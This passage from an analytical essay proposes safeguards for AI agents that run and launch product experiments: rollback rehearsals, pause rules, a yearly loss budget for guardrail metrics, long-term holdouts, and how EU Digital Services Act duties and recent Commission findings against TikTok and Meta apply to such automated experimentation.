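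Launching in stages is useful only if the company can reverse a launch. A rehearsal of the reversal should measure how long it takes and check that the restored version is acceptable, since the version OpenAI restored was also too flattering. If the company rehearses on a random half of its users, it also gets a new estimate of the launch's effect. That estimate wasn't used to decide on the launch, so the decision doesn't bias it.

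A rollback is harder when 50 launches have each done a little damage. If separate holdouts show that most of the loss came from one group of agents, the company can reverse that group's launches. Otherwise it can return everyone to the holdout's version, which 1% of users already have, but would lose every improvement made since the holdout began. Users who have left may not return after either rollback.

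Permission to stop launches should be broader than permission to start them, because a mistaken pause usually delays improvements by only a few days. The monitoring software, any guardrail owner and any reviewer should be able to pause launches, but only the owner of the affected guardrail should be able to restart them.

### A budget for small losses

Suppose the guardrail's owner in the running example allows the metric to fall by 1% a year. If each launch lowers the metric by 0.02% on average, 50 launches reach that limit. With 100 tests a week and 8% of them launched, that takes just over six weeks. After a year at that pace, 416 launches would have lowered the metric by 8%.

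If the effects appear immediately, a 1% holdout can reliably detect the loss after about 14 launches, which takes less than two weeks. The company then has more than four weeks to respond before the budget runs out.

Slow effects take away most of that time. Let *r* be the number of launches a week and δ the eventual loss from each. Suppose again that each effect approaches its final size exponentially and takes 30 days to get halfway. The time constant *T* is then 30 days divided by ln 2, or about 6.2 weeks. After *t* weeks the launches have committed the company to a loss of *r*δ*t*, but the holdout shows only

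*r*δ(*t* − *T*(1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>))

| Weeks | Launches | Eventual loss | Loss visible so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.32% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 32 | 0.64% | 0.17% |
| 6.25 | 50 | 1.00% | 0.37% |
| 11.5 | 92 | 1.84% | 1.00% |

Reliable detection now takes about 43 launches instead of 14. If the company waits until the holdout shows the full 1%, it has already committed itself to nearly twice that.

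The rule for pausing has to allow for losses on their way and for random error in the holdout. Launching should stop when

*L* + 1.645*s* + *P* ≥ *B*

*L* is the loss measured with the holdout, *s* is its standard error, *P* is the loss still to come from past launches, and *B* is the budget. With a 1% holdout, *s* is 0.1%, so the allowance for error is about 0.17%. If effects are immediate, *P* is zero and launching pauses when *L* reaches about 0.84%, after 42 launches. If effects are slow, *L* is only 0.27% after 42 launches, but *P* is another 0.57%, so launching pauses at about the same point. In both cases, the pause comes about five weeks after the start and a week before the budget runs out.

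Nobody can observe *P* directly, so the company has to estimate it. It needs long experiments that show how quickly effects develop, along with either the average loss per launch in an earlier holdout or the sum of guardrail estimates across launches. The pause helps to check these estimates, which may be wrong. After 30 days without launches, half of the remaining loss should have appeared, raising the holdout's figure from 0.27% to about 0.55%. If the figure does not move, the estimate of *P* was probably too high and launching can resume.

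A company that kept launching at this pace would always have a loss of about *r*δ*T*, or 1%, still to come. That equals the whole yearly budget, so the company could not enforce the limit without an estimate of *P*, even if its holdout were perfectly precise.

The holdout also has to be large enough for the budget. On a product with one million users, a 1% holdout has a standard error of about 1%, so the rule would block even the first launch. A 10% holdout would allow about 22 launches if effects were immediate. A smaller company needs a looser budget or far fewer launches by agents.

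The pause allows time to change what the agents launch. The agents could keep up eight launches a week all year only if the average loss per launch fell to 0.0024%. Very large tests with tight margins could achieve that, but they would also block many successful changes. Launches that raise the guardrail metric can also refill its budget. Each metric needs a separate budget so that a gain in one cannot offset harm in another.

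This budget is a proposal, and the industry has little shared knowledge to guide it. The 2026 workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe left out methods for estimating the combined effect of many changes.

### The objection that pauses delay good changes

Pausing launches delays improvements as well as harm. If each launch raised app time by about 0.07%, the average for AgentX's successful changes on the main feed, a four-week pause would hold back 32 launches with a combined gain of about 2.2%. That loss matters, although agents can keep testing during the pause and the company can launch the best results later. The 2.2% may also be too high, because adding up measured gains tends to overstate the total.

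The objection is much stronger for safety fixes. If a chatbot encourages delusions, a correction should not have to wait a month because page-layout experiments have used up a budget. Pauses should exempt safety fixes and rollbacks. The guardrail owner should decide what counts as a fix and check its effects afterwards. Teams will be tempted to relabel ordinary changes as fixes, but the ledger can show whether changes labeled as fixes become more common during pauses.

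A safety fix can also lower a guardrail metric. For example, a feature that helps teenagers sleep may reduce the time they spend in the app. The loss budget should cover only metrics that represent users' interests, so that such a fix doesn't count against it. A company that also wants a loss budget for revenue can keep it separate and let safety fixes exceed it.

### What European law requires

All these steps depend on the company being willing to follow its own rules. For platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large, the Digital Services Act adds duties that the company cannot waive. The main duties don't mention AI agents, guardrails or holdouts, but several affect automated experiments.

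| Duty | How far it reaches agent-run experiments |
|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to minors and mental well-being | Covers the recommender system that agents have changed, but hundreds of launches can happen between assessments |
| Assess risks before deploying a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them | Could cover a new ranking reward or the decision to let agents launch changes; unlikely to cover one small change |
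| Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks | Testing and adapting algorithms is among the listed options |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | Auditors can examine how the company tests and controls its systems |
| Explain the design and testing of algorithms to regulators on request | Reaches experiments directly, but only when a regulator asks |
| Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Could include experiment results if a study needs them |

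Auditors must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and their fee cannot depend on the result. If their opinion is not positive, the company has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will follow their recommendations or justifies not doing so. The company must also publish the audit and the results of its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report, although it may remove confidential information.

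*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires a company to give its auditors, before the audit starts, a description of its internal controls, with all present and past measurements of the related indicators. The auditors also get access to testing environments and staff. They must check how the company decided which features could have a critical impact, and compare how it dealt with risks before and after each protective measure. If they have reasonable doubts, they must run their own tests.

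The rules do not require a company to keep an experiment ledger or a holdout, though both would be obvious evidence for such an audit. The company must keep the documents behind its risk assessments for at least three years, but this covers experiment records only if the assessments relied on them. Auditors have a reason to consider small problems together, because the rules define material deviations "individually or aggregated", but no rule requires them to add up guardrail losses.

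### How the EU has applied the law to recommender systems

By late 2026 the European Commission had turned to the design of recommender systems, but these cases were still at a preliminary stage. In February it provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports a possible fine of up to 6% of ByteDance's worldwide turnover and quotes TikTok's reply that the findings are "categorically false and entirely meritless". The Commission said TikTok should change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll and adapting its recommender. It had examined TikTok's internal data and documents as well as its risk reports, so a company's own experiment results could become evidence in such a case.

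In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. *EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the possible fines at up to $12 billion.

The Commission's preliminary finding in November bears more directly on accumulating harm. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Each video may be acceptable on its own, so a metric that scores videos one at a time would miss the harm caused by the sequence, just as a test of one launch misses the combined effect of 200.

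TikTok's own risk assessment has gaps that resemble those in a badly designed guardrail. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that it gives one rating to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", so readers cannot tell how much risk the recommender adds. TikTok has a system that spreads out similar videos, but the assessment states no margin for how much repetition is tolerated. TikTok partly cites the number of rule-breaking videos it removed to support its rating of the remaining risk, but the system for spreading out videos deals with ones that break no rule.

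Isola argues that such a measure should be judged by whether people see fewer harmful sequences, and for less time. A randomised experiment could measure both.

None of these findings depends on whether people or agents ran the platforms' experiments, so a company cannot avoid its duties by automating the experiments. Enforcement is slow, however. According to the law firm Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024. The preliminary finding on the feed came 141 weeks later. Agents launching eight changes a week would have launched more than 1,100 in that time.

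### Proposals for year-long holdouts

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes an outside check that fits automated experimentation better. Platforms would have to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results without personal data, and let an independent third party audit them. The holdouts would cover every design change, however small, whether a person or an AI agent made it.

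A comparison at the end of the year captures most slow effects. If launches are spread evenly through the year and each effect takes a month to reach half its final size, the comparison shows about 88% of the eventual loss. But a 1% budget runs out long before a yearly result arrives, so the company would still need to check the holdout every week or two. The public could receive the yearly figure and the dates of any pauses.

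The Knight-Georgetown Institute also wants platforms to disclose the metrics they use to judge the teams that design recommender systems. This would help outsiders see whether a guardrail's owner is independent of the target. The equivalent for an agent is its target metric and the limits it works under, which the proposal would cover only if it named them.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's guidance for countries outside the United States adds a duty to measure and publish the total harm to groups at particular risk. A holdout can help if it is large enough to analyse those groups separately. If 2% of the running example's users belong to such a group, a 1% holdout contains 20,000 of them and can reliably detect only losses of about 2% or more within the group. To detect a loss of 0.4%, the company would have to hold out about half of the group, which would be hard to justify if the launches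 included protections the group needs.
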